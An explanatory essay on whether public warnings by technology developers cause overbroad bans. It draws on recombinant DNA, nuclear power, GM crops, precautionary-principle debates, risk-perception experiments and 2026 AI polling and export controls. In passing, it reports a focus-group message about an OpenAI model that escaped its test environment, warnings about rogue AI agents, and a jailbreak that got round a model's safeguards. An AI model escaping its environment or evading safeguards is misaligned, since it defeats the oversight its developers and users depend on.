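# When Warnings About a Technology Lead to Broad Bans Instead of Targeted Safety Rules

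## What makes a ban overbroad, and what is being claimed

Governments have responded to warnings about new technologies in different ways. In the mid-1970s, molecular biologists warned that recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms, might produce dangerous microbes. The US National Institutes of Health responded with laboratory rules that were stricter for riskier experiments, and the research continued. After warnings about nuclear power, Germany passed a law that closed every power reactor in the country. The United States reviewed genetically modified crops case by case, while Europe stopped approving them for years.

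A ban is overbroad when it covers more than the danger people warned about. Some critics of today's AI companies think such bans come about because developers frighten the public and officials then forbid far more than they need to. This is a claim about cause and effect, and its premise is doubtful in several of the best-known cases, because the developers were reassuring the public.

### The claim in a strong and a weak form

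The strong claim is that developers' warnings cause overbroad bans. A developer warning is a public statement of danger by people or companies who build the technology, including employees who dissent or resign. Jon Decker, who directs the advocacy group American Commitment, came close to the strong claim in *How Anthropic's 'destroy the world' doomerism backfired on America* (Washington Examiner, 2026). He argued that the AI company Anthropic had begged for government intervention and so brought on US export controls, first on its own most advanced models in June 2026 and then on a model from its rival OpenAI. He quotes an unnamed Trump administration official who made the same point in Politico, saying that "you can't tell everyone that your product might destroy the world" and expect the government to stay out of it.

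The weak claim is that warnings raise the chance of a ban under certain conditions, such as a recent accident or a regulator nobody trusts. Most people who worry about alarm seem to hold something like this. The AI researcher Andrew Ng, in *Why People Don't Trust AI and What to Do About It*, wrote that populist anger "raises the risk" of laws that hamper AI development. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly warns that exaggerated fear "can lead to bad policy". The cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that anyone who pours trillions into building something powerful enough to scare people should expect the government to take an interest. Linthicum's version differs from Decker's because, if the product's power draws the government in, it would have done so even if the company had kept quiet.

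The events of 2026 count against the strong claim. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) quotes sources who say officials acted in June after Amazon told them about a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's model Fable that could expose its hacking abilities. By their account, a report of one specific fault prompted the order. Years of alarming speeches may have prepared officials to take that report seriously, but that is the weak claim. In September, technology executives were urgently calling for regulation, but Congress and the president were in no hurry to act, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

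Whether warnings lead to an intervention is also a separate question from whether the intervention is too broad. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, two critics of heavy regulation quoted in the R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation*, called the dispute "no surprise" but still thought the government's move was "horrible for the broader AI ecosystem".

### Five kinds of restriction

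People often use "ban" for any law that stops something, but a halt that expires after a year restricts much less than a permanent one.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | A law or order that forbids an activity with no set end date | The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, under which states may not develop, produce or stockpile such weapons |
| Moratorium | A temporary halt, which a date, a study or a new rule brings to an end | The pause in certain recombinant DNA experiments that biologists called for in 1974 |
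| Conditional ban | A halt that ends only when a stated condition comes true | California's 1976 law against new nuclear plants until the federal government approves a way to dispose of their waste |
| Phase-out | A schedule for closing existing plants or ending existing uses | Germany's nuclear exit, which closed the last three reactors in April 2023 |
| Targeted rule | A rule whose demands rise with the risk, and which lets an activity proceed once it meets them | Biosafety levels, which require tighter containment for more dangerous microbes |

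A technology can be halted without a law that bans it. The European Union had a de facto moratorium on new genetically modified crops between 1998 and 2004, when it approved none although no law required it to stop. Rules that permit an activity can also stop it by making it too expensive. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, from AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, gives American nuclear power as an example. The federal government had not banned new reactors, but no US reactor on which construction began after 1978 came into service until 2023. AI Impacts attributes this to a regulatory "ratchet", in which each round of rules added to the cost.

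### Four tests of overbreadth

The people a law restricts nearly always call it overbroad. Four questions make that charge easier to check. They draw on guidelines in the *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), which the European Commission, the EU's executive, wrote for cases where officials must act before the science is settled. A "yes" to any of the questions is evidence that the law is overbroad.

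1. *Does the law cover activities that the warning did not name?* The Commission asks officials to consider less restrictive measures that protect people equally well, such as tighter controls or lower exposure. A bill from 1995 shows what the test catches. After the Oklahoma City bombing, as Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan recount in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed to make it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. On its face that first draft would have caught a chemistry lecturer as well as a bomber. The version that eventually passed applied only to people who knowingly helped a crime.

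2. *Does it treat low and high risk alike?* The Commission's rule of non-discrimination has two halves. Officials should treat comparable situations alike, and they should treat different situations differently unless they have objective grounds for doing otherwise. The Commission also objects to arbitrary distinctions based on how someone made a product.

3. *Does it offer no route to permission by showing safety?* Many countries forbid the sale of a new drug, pesticide or food additive until its maker has produced evidence that it is safe. This is strict, but the maker knows what to do. A law that forbids the drug whatever the trials find offers no such way out.

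4. *Does it lack both an end date and a review?* The Commission wants officials to re-examine precautionary measures as knowledge grows. The World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and on animal and plant health similarly lets members restrict goods provisionally when evidence is thin, provided they look for the missing evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time. The Commission reads that as a link to the state of the science and not to the calendar. A ban without an expiry date can therefore pass this test if somebody has a duty to reopen it.

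The first test depends heavily on how the warning is worded. When biologists name particular experiments, it is easy to see whether the law restricts more than those. But when a company says its product might destroy the world, hardly any restriction goes beyond the stated danger, so the test is of little use. A vague warning can therefore lead to a very broad law that technically goes no further than the warning.

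An order can also look narrow but rest on a sweeping standard, so the tests have to examine both. The June controls applied to two of Anthropic's models. *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, quotes a statement from Anthropic objecting that the same standard across the industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments", and that less capable models could do what officials were complaining about.

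Kapoor and Narayanan instead call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal process of government. They use these criteria to judge how much justification a measure needs. The criteria overlap only partly with the four tests. For example, a parliament can pass an overbroad ban after years of debate and an ordinary vote.

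### Who gives the warning

Companies know their own products best, but they also have a financial stake in the rules. Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to be trying to win public favour and set the terms of their own safety protocols, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). A legislator who shares that suspicion may ignore a company's warning, or may believe it and write rules very different from the ones the company wanted.

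Scientists in the field often attach a remedy to the warning. Rao (2026), in *Calls for AI regulation grow as experts warn of dystopian future*, reported that one of the so-called godfathers of AI wanted the world to approach it "like other critical technologies" such as medicine or aviation. Both work under targeted rules, and neither is banned. Other warnings come from dissenting insiders, such as the three General Electric engineers who contradicted their own industry's assurances by resigning in 1976 over the safety of nuclear reactors.

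Outside campaigners have the least access to the technology and sometimes get the facts wrong. For example, the digital rights group AccessNow alleged that Microsoft had trained its voice generator Vall-E by secretly listening to users' calls, but Microsoft had used a public collection of audio recordings (Center for Data Innovation, 2023). The Center, a technology-policy think tank, describes a recurring cycle of "tech panics" in which fear is low while only inventors and experts know about a tool, and rises once "doomsayers" notice it. The strong claim requires the alarm to start inside the industry, but in this account it starts outside.

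A warning counts as a developer warning only if it comes from companies, scientists who build the technology or dissenting insiders, so what a case can prove depends heavily on who frightened the public. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Ng (2026) offers nuclear power as a lesson for AI, arguing that overblown fear stifled it and that millions died early from the air pollution of other energy sources. But Ng blames that fear on oil companies, which were competitors of nuclear power. If Ng is right, the nuclear case shows that alarm can do great damage, but it doesn't show that alarm from developers did any.

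### The precautionary principle

Much of the argument over broad bans is about how long to wait for evidence. The precautionary principle says that governments may, or in some versions must, act against a serious danger before science has established it, and the difference between allowing action and requiring it is important.

In the weak version of the precautionary principle, uncertainty is no excuse for doing nothing. The 1992 Rio Declaration, which 172 countries adopted, provides that a lack of full scientific certainty shall not be a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. This permits regulation without specifying its form. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, considers the weak version a truism, but a useful one against people who demand proof of harm before they will spend anything.

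The strong version of the precautionary principle makes regulation the default and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. The text usually cited for it is the Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists issued in 1998. Julian Morris (2000), quoted in Ahteensuu's *Weak and Strong Interpretations of the Precautionary Principle*, summarized the strong version as "take no action unless you are certain that it will do no harm". The legal scholar Richard Stewart, whose classification Sunstein uses, distinguishes four versions of the principle. Under the mildest, uncertainty does not rule out regulation. Another adds a margin of safety, and a stricter one requires the best available technology. The strictest, which Stewart calls "prohibitory", forbids an activity with an uncertain potential for substantial harm unless its supporters can show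 that it presents "no appreciable risk".

Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle, if taken seriously, would forbid everything, including the precautions it requires. Banning nuclear power carries risks because people will burn other fuels instead, and delaying a medicine carries risks too. Sunstein thinks people find the principle workable only because they look at one set of risks and overlook the rest.

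Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that American law already applies the strong version in some areas without causing paralysis. For example, the Food and Drug Administration keeps new drugs off the market until their makers justify selling them. Sachs limits the principle to serious threats and treats the initial hold as a presumption that a firm can overturn. The measure can be as mild as a warning label. For chemicals, Sachs would add "regulatory offramps", which would let makers keep selling a hazardous substance after showing that people can use it safely.

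I find Sachs more persuasive on paralysis, at least for a principle limited in this way, but the exchange also shows where a strong rule becomes overbroad.

Even Stewart's prohibitory version formally passes the third test, because it lets supporters of an activity show that it is safe enough. Whether they can do so in practice depends on the standard of proof. A company can run trials to show that a risk is small, but it cannot prove that no damage will ever occur. The president of Friends of the Earth asked for that kind of proof before a US Senate subcommittee in 2002, when he called for a halt to human cloning and similar activities until science shows that the damage "will not occur".

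But the precautionary principle does not explain which warnings end in bans. Sunstein points out that Europe has been more cautious than the United States about hormones in beef, while the United States has been more cautious than Europe about mad cow disease in beef and donated blood. Governments in both places invoke precaution for some dangers but not others, so some other factor must determine when they do.

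### When a broad ban is the right answer

A law can fail several of the four tests and still be wise. The Commission insists on proportion but accepts that a total ban is sometimes "the sole possible response". One reason is that some harm is irreversible. If it will surface only in twenty years, or will fall on later generations, the last chance to prevent it is at the moment of exposure, and a rule written only after the harmful uses are known will come too late. The size of the worst case also matters. Sunstein, a critic of strong precaution, grants that a 1 in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves extremely serious attention, although the expected toll is one death.

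Enforcement is the other reason. A narrow rule works only if inspectors can tell the forbidden use from the permitted one. Where they cannot, a wider ban may be the only enforceable rule. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) found that governments can control physical things, such as the materials for nuclear weapons, much more easily than information.

A broad ban can also go unenforced. AI Impacts notes that the Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons after signing the treaty against them. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that efforts to keep powerful AI out of the wrong hands would have to become steadily more intrusive, because rivals can match the leading models within months. They want anyone who proposes extraordinary measures to state in advance where those measures would stop.

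A disagreement about how much risk is acceptable underlies these disputes, and no test can settle it. The Commission calls that choice "eminently political". Two people can agree on every fact about a reactor and still disagree about whether closing it was excessive.

Whether a law is overbroad is also a separate question from whether the danger it addresses is real, since even a carefully tailored rule can address a danger that never existed. Researchers call a rule against a nonexistent danger a regulatory false positive. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) collected 88 cases that somebody had described as false positives and judged only four to be genuine. That result is a reason to be wary of claims that a regulation was needless, but it doesn't show how many of the other 84 rules were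 broader than necessary.

### Why a list of bans cannot show what causes bans

We can't answer the question by collecting famous bans and looking for warnings that came before them. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes (1990) took three well-regarded studies in comparative politics that had chosen their cases by outcome. She retested their arguments on cases chosen without regard to outcome, and the conclusions changed each time.

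Testing whether warnings lead to bans requires looking at the technologies that were not banned as well as those that were. Suppose developers warned about 80 of 100 technologies, and governments imposed broad bans on 10, 8 of them after a warning. Someone who looked only at the bans would see that 80 per cent followed a warning and might suspect that warnings caused them. But governments banned 8 of the 80 technologies with a warning and 2 of the 20 without one, which is 10 per cent of each group, so in this example warnings made a ban no more likely.

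Existing collections have this problem in both directions. AI Impacts lists technologies that regulation or public resistance held back, and notes that most technologies are not held back this way. *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner, 2013) describes most cases in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* reports as early warnings that led to no preventive action. Counting bans would make warnings look powerful in the first collection and useless in the second.

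Adding every technology that escaped a ban would not fix this. Ballpoint pens, for example, drew neither warnings nor bans because they are harmless. Real danger can produce both warnings and bans, and the two will then occur together even if legislators ignored developers. Collier and Mahoney observe in *Insights and Pitfalls* that disputes over selection bias often come down to the choice of comparison group. The useful comparison here is among technologies that informed people seriously feared, where some developers warned and others reassured, and where some governments chose a ban and others a targeted rule. There are too few such cases for statistics to settle much, so much of the evidence has to come from the order of events within each case, including who spoke first, what they asked for, and who wrote the law.

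## How a warning changes what the public wants

A warning can lead to a ban by changing public opinion. People hear that a technology is dangerous, become more worried about it and start to prefer a ban to safety rules, and legislators then respond. Any of these steps can fail. Most people know that aircraft can crash, for example, but they want strict inspections rather than an end to flying. Since the 1970s, researchers have studied how worry grows, but they know much less about when worried people want a ban.

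### Dread and unknown risk

In the late 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues began asking people to rate long lists of hazards. In one early study, League of Women Voters members, college students, business club members and risk experts judged the riskiness of 30 activities and technologies, including handguns, swimming and nuclear power. Participants also scored the hazards on seven-point scales for characteristics such as whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it and whether it could kill many people at once.

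Many of these ratings went together. A hazard that people thought uncontrollable, for instance, was often one that they also thought catastrophic. The researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method that reduces many overlapping ratings to a few underlying ones. In *Perception of risk* (1987), Slovic described the two main factors for a longer list of 81 hazards:

- *Dread risk* is high when people see a hazard as uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfair in its distribution of dangers and benefits. Nuclear weapons and nuclear power scored highest.
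- *Unknown risk* is high when people see a hazard as new, invisible, poorly understood and slow to show its harm. DNA technology scored near the top, and it was above average on dread as well.

The League members and the students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 items, while the experts ranked it twentieth. The experts' rankings followed the number of deaths per year fairly closely. The other groups didn't believe that nuclear power killed many people in an ordinary year either, but they worried about an exceptionally bad year. Radiation alone doesn't explain why they ranked it first, because people judged X-rays to be more voluntary, more familiar and much less dreadful than nuclear power.

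The more people dreaded a hazard, the more they wanted it strictly regulated. This correlation is the usual evidence that frightening warnings lead to harsh laws, but it compares different hazards, so it doesn't show that a warning can raise dread of a technology from low to high. It also doesn't distinguish support for a ban from support for a demanding safety rule, since "strict regulation" could mean either.

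### Risk amplification

In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) tried to explain why the public response to some hazards grows far beyond what technical experts expect. They borrowed the idea of amplification from communications theory, in which everyone who relays a signal can strengthen or weaken it. In their account, scientists, government agencies, journalists, campaigners and friends relay signals about a hazard.

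Amplification happens in two stages, the first of which is the spread of information. Kasperson and colleagues list four features that can increase the information's effect: a large volume of coverage, open disagreement among experts, dramatic content, and words or images with strong associations, such as the mushroom cloud in discussions of nuclear energy. A large volume of coverage can raise concern even if the coverage is balanced.

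The second stage is society's response, which depends on what people think an event means for the future. A small accident in a recombinant DNA laboratory may alarm the wider public much more than a train crash that kills many people. People understand trains, but they take the laboratory accident as a sign that nobody understands or controls the risk.

The effects of a warning can spread to companies that did nothing wrong. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese in the 1980s, French rivals at first celebrated, but worldwide consumption of the cheese from all producers then fell by more than 25 per cent.

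Society can also play down a risk. Kasperson and colleagues give smoking, indoor radon and driving without a seat belt as examples of serious dangers that attracted little public interest. They reject the idea that there is one true risk that the public distorts. A strong reaction to a small accident may be a reasonable response to poor management, so it does not by itself show that the resulting law is overbroad.

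The framework is better at describing a reaction than at predicting one, and its creators called it "fledgling". But researchers have since tested parts of it. *Social amplification of risk*, a later analysis of 128 hazard events, found that amplification substantially shaped the events' social and economic effects. It also found that amplification varied systematically with the characteristics of the hazard, so it doesn't depend only on what journalists choose to cover.

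Jagiello and Hills (2018) tested how a message changes as people pass it on. They gave participants balanced information about a topic that was either high or low in dread, and each participant passed a message to the next in a chain. Messages contained more negative statements the further they travelled, especially on the high-dread topic. Showing participants the original balanced information again did not correct the bias. If a scientist warns about three particular experiments, the warning may be about the whole field by the time it reaches a legislator.

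### Why trust is hard to regain

People lose trust in a hazard's managers faster than they gain it. In a 1993 article, Slovic described a study in which college students read 45 invented news items about a nuclear power plant near their homes and rated how much each would change their trust in its managers. Bad news had a much larger effect than good news. The only good news with a substantial effect was that a board of local citizens had the legal power to close the plant. Slovic thought bad news had more effect partly because bad events such as accidents are easier to notice than a year of safe operation.

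The students reacted to imaginary stories, so the difference may be larger or smaller in real politics. Kasperson and colleagues reached a similar view from other evidence and repeat the physicist Alvin Weinberg's remark that it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them.

Whether people believe a warning depends partly on who gives it. Kasperson and colleagues expect people to believe a group of Nobel laureates more readily than a press release from the nuclear industry. They also list events that could send an especially strong signal, including an official or company executive resigning on grounds of conscience. The public may conclude that the remaining managers are hiding the danger. Such a resignation therefore makes the technology seem more dangerous and also makes people doubt whoever would have to carry out a safety rule.

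### When a ban looks better than a rule

Fear and distrust affect the choice between a ban and a targeted rule in different ways. A simple calculation of expected losses, using invented numbers, illustrates this, though few people would do such a calculation before answering a pollster.

Suppose that a ban costs society the benefit it gives up, *B*. A targeted rule costs *c* to follow, and it may also fail. If *p* is the chance of harm without a working rule, *H* is the size of the harm and *e* is the chance that the rule works, then the expected losses are:

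- Ban: *B*
- Targeted rule: *c* + *p* × *H* × (1 − *e*)

Let *B* be 10 and *c* be 1.

| Illustration | *p* | *H* | *e* | Loss under the rule | Loss under the ban | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People expect the rule to work | 0.2 | 100 | 0.8 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 10 | Rule |
| People expect the rule to fail | 0.2 | 100 | 0.3 | 1 + 14 = 15 | 10 | Ban |
| The harm is ten times larger | 0.2 | 1,000 | 0.8 | 1 + 40 = 41 | 10 | Ban |

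The first two rows assume the same danger and differ only in confidence in the rule. With these numbers, the ban becomes the better choice once *e* falls below 0.55. Two people who are equally afraid of a technology can therefore disagree about banning it because one trusts the regulator and the other does not. Greater alarm can also make a ban the better choice without any loss of trust. If *e* stays at 0.8 and *H* at 100, the ban is better once people put the chance of harm above 45 per cent.

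The third row shows the argument for banning the most dangerous technologies. If the possible harm is enormous, even a small chance that the rule fails can outweigh the benefits of going ahead. The reasoning is valid, but the calculation assumes that the ban always works. If a ban works with probability *b*, its expected loss is *B* + *p* × *H* × (1 − *b*), and it beats the rule only when *p* × *H* × (*b* − *e*) is greater than *B* − *c*. A huge *H* then favours the ban only if the ban is more likely to work than the rule, which may not be true of a national ban that foreign rivals ignore.

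### Whether announcing precautions calms people

Announcing a safety rule should reassure people who expect such rules to work. Wiedemann and Schütz (2005) tested this with mobile phone masts in *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*. Some Europeans feared the masts because of "electrosmog", the electromagnetic fields that phones and masts give off.

In the first experiment, 246 students and employees of the University of Innsbruck read a short text about the debate over electrosmog, including an international commission's view that existing exposure limits protected the public. One group read only this. The other three each read about a different precaution as well: keeping exposure as low as possible, keeping masts away from schools and hospitals, or making the limits ten times stricter, as Switzerland had done in some areas. Everyone then rated how threatened they felt by electrosmog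 on a scale from 1 to 7.

The groups that read about a precaution felt more threatened than the group that did not (*F* = 3.95, *p* = 0.009), although the difference was not quite statistically significant for the group that read about exposure minimization. Judging from the test statistic, the choice of text explained about 5 per cent of the variation in people's answers. Some participants also read that scientists were unsure whether current protection was sufficient, which made no detectable difference. People seem to have taken the precaution itself as a sign of danger.

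The second experiment had only 84 participants. Some of them read that many local authorities wanted residents to have a say in where masts went. Reading this lowered trust in public health protection (*F* = 5.53, *p* = 0.021) but did not significantly change how threatened people felt. Wiedemann and Schütz accept that critics may call their effects small, but point out that they are still the opposite of what politicians hope for.

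Later research mostly supports this, but the effect looks weaker and less specific. *Does precautionary information about electromagnetic fields trigger nocebo responses?* describes an earlier experiment in which people became more worried after reading any brochure about electromagnetic fields, whether or not it mentioned precautions. *Does personal relevance moderate communication effects?* (Eggeling-Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2020 review that found small increases in worry about phones and masts, no significant effect on worry about the fields in general, and inconsistent effects on trust.

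Eggeling-Böcker and colleagues then ran a much larger experiment, with 727 people in Germany and 721 in Greece. Half or slightly more in each country read tips for reducing their exposure, such as keeping phone calls short. The tips raised only one of three measures of perceived risk, and only in Germany. Germans who read the tips rated the danger of using a phone without precautions at 3.56 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.21 among those who did not. Trust did not fall in either country, and people who read the tips felt more able to protect themselves.

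A study of food labels points in the opposite direction from the Innsbruck experiments. Vermont was the only American state where a law requiring labels on genetically engineered food took effect. The labels appeared in July 2016, and some stayed on packages for months after a federal law replaced the state's. Many scientific organizations opposed mandatory labels, and a common worry was that shoppers would read them as a health warning. Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018), in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, used 7,871 survey responses to compare the change in opposition to such food in Vermont with the change in the rest of the country over the same period. On a five-point scale, average opposition fell from 3.85 to 3.62 in Vermont after the labels appeared, while it rose slightly elsewhere, from 3.23 to 3.27. Opposition in Vermont therefore fell by about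 0.28 points relative to the rest of the country.

Kolodinsky and Lusk report that opposition fell by 19 per cent. That figure comes from the largest of their five estimates, 0.59 points, which allows for different trends in Vermont and elsewhere. The simple estimate, 0.28 points, is about 7 per cent of Vermont's starting level. The surveys also asked Vermonters whether they supported or opposed genetically modified organisms in the food supply, but asked people elsewhere how concerned they were that such food was a health hazard. Subtracting the earlier difference between Vermont and elsewhere corrects for this only if the effect of asking different questions stayed constant.

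The timing of the surveys also weakens the study's evidence that labels reassured people. Opposition in Vermont was unusually high in March 2016, at 4.01, and fell to 3.47 in November. By March 2017 it was back to 3.72, almost the same as in March 2014. The study is still good evidence that labels did not alarm people.

The results may differ because people have more control over some risks than others. A shopper can use a label to avoid a product and a phone user can make shorter calls, but people can do little about a mast near a school. Kolodinsky and Lusk mention this explanation but could not test it. If it is right, a targeted rule is less likely to increase fear when it gives people a choice.

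### Experiments with warnings about AI

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest of the recent experiments on AI warnings. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 people for three online surveys in 2024, all in the United States except for 1,500 British participants. Some read five headlines with short summaries about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about current harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing.

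Headlines about existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival, made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the increase was 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 points in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third study, the increase was 0.31 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about current harms, which every group considered more likely than a catastrophe.

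This is solid evidence that warnings change beliefs, at least for a few minutes. But the main results are about how people see the risks, and people could agree that AI might cause a catastrophe without wanting a ban.

People can change their minds much more after a longer argument. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk and discussion at Harvard University. The median estimate of existential risk from advanced AI, if its development continued unimpeded, rose from 50 per cent to 70 per cent. Those who knew least about the subject beforehand tended to change their estimates most. But an audience that starts at 50 per cent is not typical of the public, and people who have just heard a persuasive speaker may return to their earlier views within a week.

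Two other studies suggest that greater worry does not always change what people want governments to do. *The As-If Machine* (2026) tested an AI system that helps people write a story about how a policy risk could affect their own lives. The stories made distant risks feel closer but changed which policies people supported only in some areas. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) looks at the public debate since the launch of ChatGPT and argues that little strong evidence shows that prominent extinction warnings have increased interest in AI regulation. It recommends talking about more concrete harms instead.

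Campaigners have begun testing which order of arguments works best. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious held focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, using dials to record their reactions to messages. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then describing an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment, and only then discussing future catastrophes. This sequence won support for "safety guardrails" among both conservatives and liberals. Focus groups are small and have no control group, so they are better for finding a promising message than for measuring its effect.

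None of these AI experiments gave people the same warning from different speakers, such as a company executive, an academic and a campaigner, which is the comparison most relevant to the claim about developers. People may find a company more believable when it says its own product is dangerous, because the admission could cost it money. They may also conclude that the company can't control what it makes. Or they may suspect a sales pitch and ignore the warning.

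### How the question changes the answer

American polls show wide concern about AI, but support for stopping it varies greatly with the wording of the question. Some of the clearest comparisons come from *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) by the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours AI regulation. It reports a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters that asked people to choose between pairs of policies. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which has campaigned for a pause in AI development, asked about a pause on its own. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll published on September 30 after warnings about rogue AI agents, offered four options for the pace of development.

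| Poll | What it put to people | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on systems more powerful than today's | 66% standards, 21% ban |
| AI Policy Institute | A temporary ban, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute | Companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it can be controlled | 82% agree |
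| Future of Life Institute | An immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds support it |
| Quinnipiac University | Four options for the pace of AI development | 30% stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |

An advocate could use this table to argue that either a fifth or four-fifths of Americans want to stop advanced AI. The 82 per cent agreed with what was effectively a conditional ban, but that question offered no alternative, and people tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements. When voters could choose between safety standards and a ban, three times as many chose the standards as the ban.

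A demand for proof of safety is much harder to meet than a demand for an evaluation. Someone who supports a pause until safety is proven may expect a few months of testing, but a law with the same wording could keep the pause in place for decades.

The Future of Life Institute also found that nearly three-quarters of Americans supported slow, heavily regulated development. At least a third must have supported both that and an immediate pause, so the two groups shouldn't be counted as separate camps. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) deals with this by measuring support for slowing AI down and support for banning it on separate scales. But its scale for bans still combines three proposals: banning AI that is smarter than humans, data centres large enough to train it, and the development of sentient AI.

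The AI Policy Institute's questions about data centres come closest to testing the expected-loss calculation. Fifty-seven per cent of voters preferred banning a local data centre to allowing one with no AI-specific rules. When the alternative was a data centre with mandatory safeguards, support for a ban fell to 38 per cent, and 47 per cent preferred to allow the data centre. Many people apparently wanted a ban only because the alternative had no AI-specific rules. The 38 per cent who still preferred a ban presumably include people who object to noise, energy use or AI itself, objections that safety rules would not settle.

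In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, yet 86 per cent supported making those companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. People who distrust a company may therefore still accept a targeted rule if someone else enforces it. This fits how Slovic's students reacted to a citizens' board, and suggests that trust in the regulator matters more than trust in the developer.

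Polls taken after the industry's warnings in September 2026 mostly found support for slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported an AP-NORC poll in which 64 per cent chose "too fast" and 27 per cent "about right". About 8 in 10 considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. People can want that without supporting a ban.

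It is hard to tell how much of this the warnings caused. Quinnipiac found that 53 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March, but that question did not cover catastrophe or policy. The nine-point gap between the 21 per cent who chose a ban in June and the 30 per cent who chose to stop in September does not measure the warnings' effect either. The June question set a ban directly against safety standards, while the September question offered a stop that would end once somebody could evaluate the systems.

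## Scientists who warned and proposed the rules themselves: recombinant DNA and mirror life

The biologists who were using recombinant DNA gave the first public warning about it, and they included a plan for what to do next. If developers' warnings generally cause overbroad bans, we would expect one here, because the biologists were eminent, they were warning about new infectious organisms, and DNA technology later ranked near the top of Slovic's scale for unknown risk.

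### From a conference vote to the Berg letter

In June 1973, scientists at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids in New Hampshire heard that researchers could now join DNA from very different organisms. A majority voted to tell the National Academy of Sciences that they were concerned. The conference's co-chairs, Singer and Soll (1973), wrote that new kinds of viruses "with biological activity of unpredictable nature" might eventually result, and that some hybrid molecules could endanger laboratory workers and the public. They asked for a study committee, which could recommend guidelines if it thought them necessary.

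The Academy put the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg in charge of the committee. Berg had earlier given up a plan to put DNA from a tumour virus into bacteria. According to Time's *Doomsday*, other scientists were now planning that kind of experiment and asking colleagues for the plasmids they needed (small rings of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria). Berg recalled being "really shocked".

The committee published its letter in *Science* on July 26, 1974. In it, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment:

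- *Type 1* was building plasmids that might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that those bacteria did not already have. It also covered new combinations of resistance to clinically useful antibiotics.
- *Type 2* was joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

The main worry was the bacterium *E. coli*, which biologists used to copy the new molecules. Some strains live in the human gut and swap genes with other bacteria, so a dangerous gene might spread. For experiments with ordinary animal DNA, the committee advised caution but not delay. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to consider setting up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early the next year. The eleven signatories admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated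 risk" and that some worthwhile experiments would have to wait.

Later accounts often make the request sound broader than it was. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes a moratorium on recombinant DNA research, although the letter's request did not apply to most such research. No law required the halt, but the same history reports that everyone observed it, even though many scientists protested.

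### Asilomar

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide whether the pause should end. They agreed that most of the work should go ahead with safeguards. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, by the organizers Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, set out the central principle that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible.

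The participants described four levels of risk. At the lowest, researchers wore laboratory coats and did not eat or smoke at the bench. At the highest, they worked behind air locks and showered before leaving. The participants also wanted biologists to breed bacteria that could barely survive outside a laboratory. If such a strain escaped down a drain, it would probably die, so safety would depend less on people avoiding mistakes.

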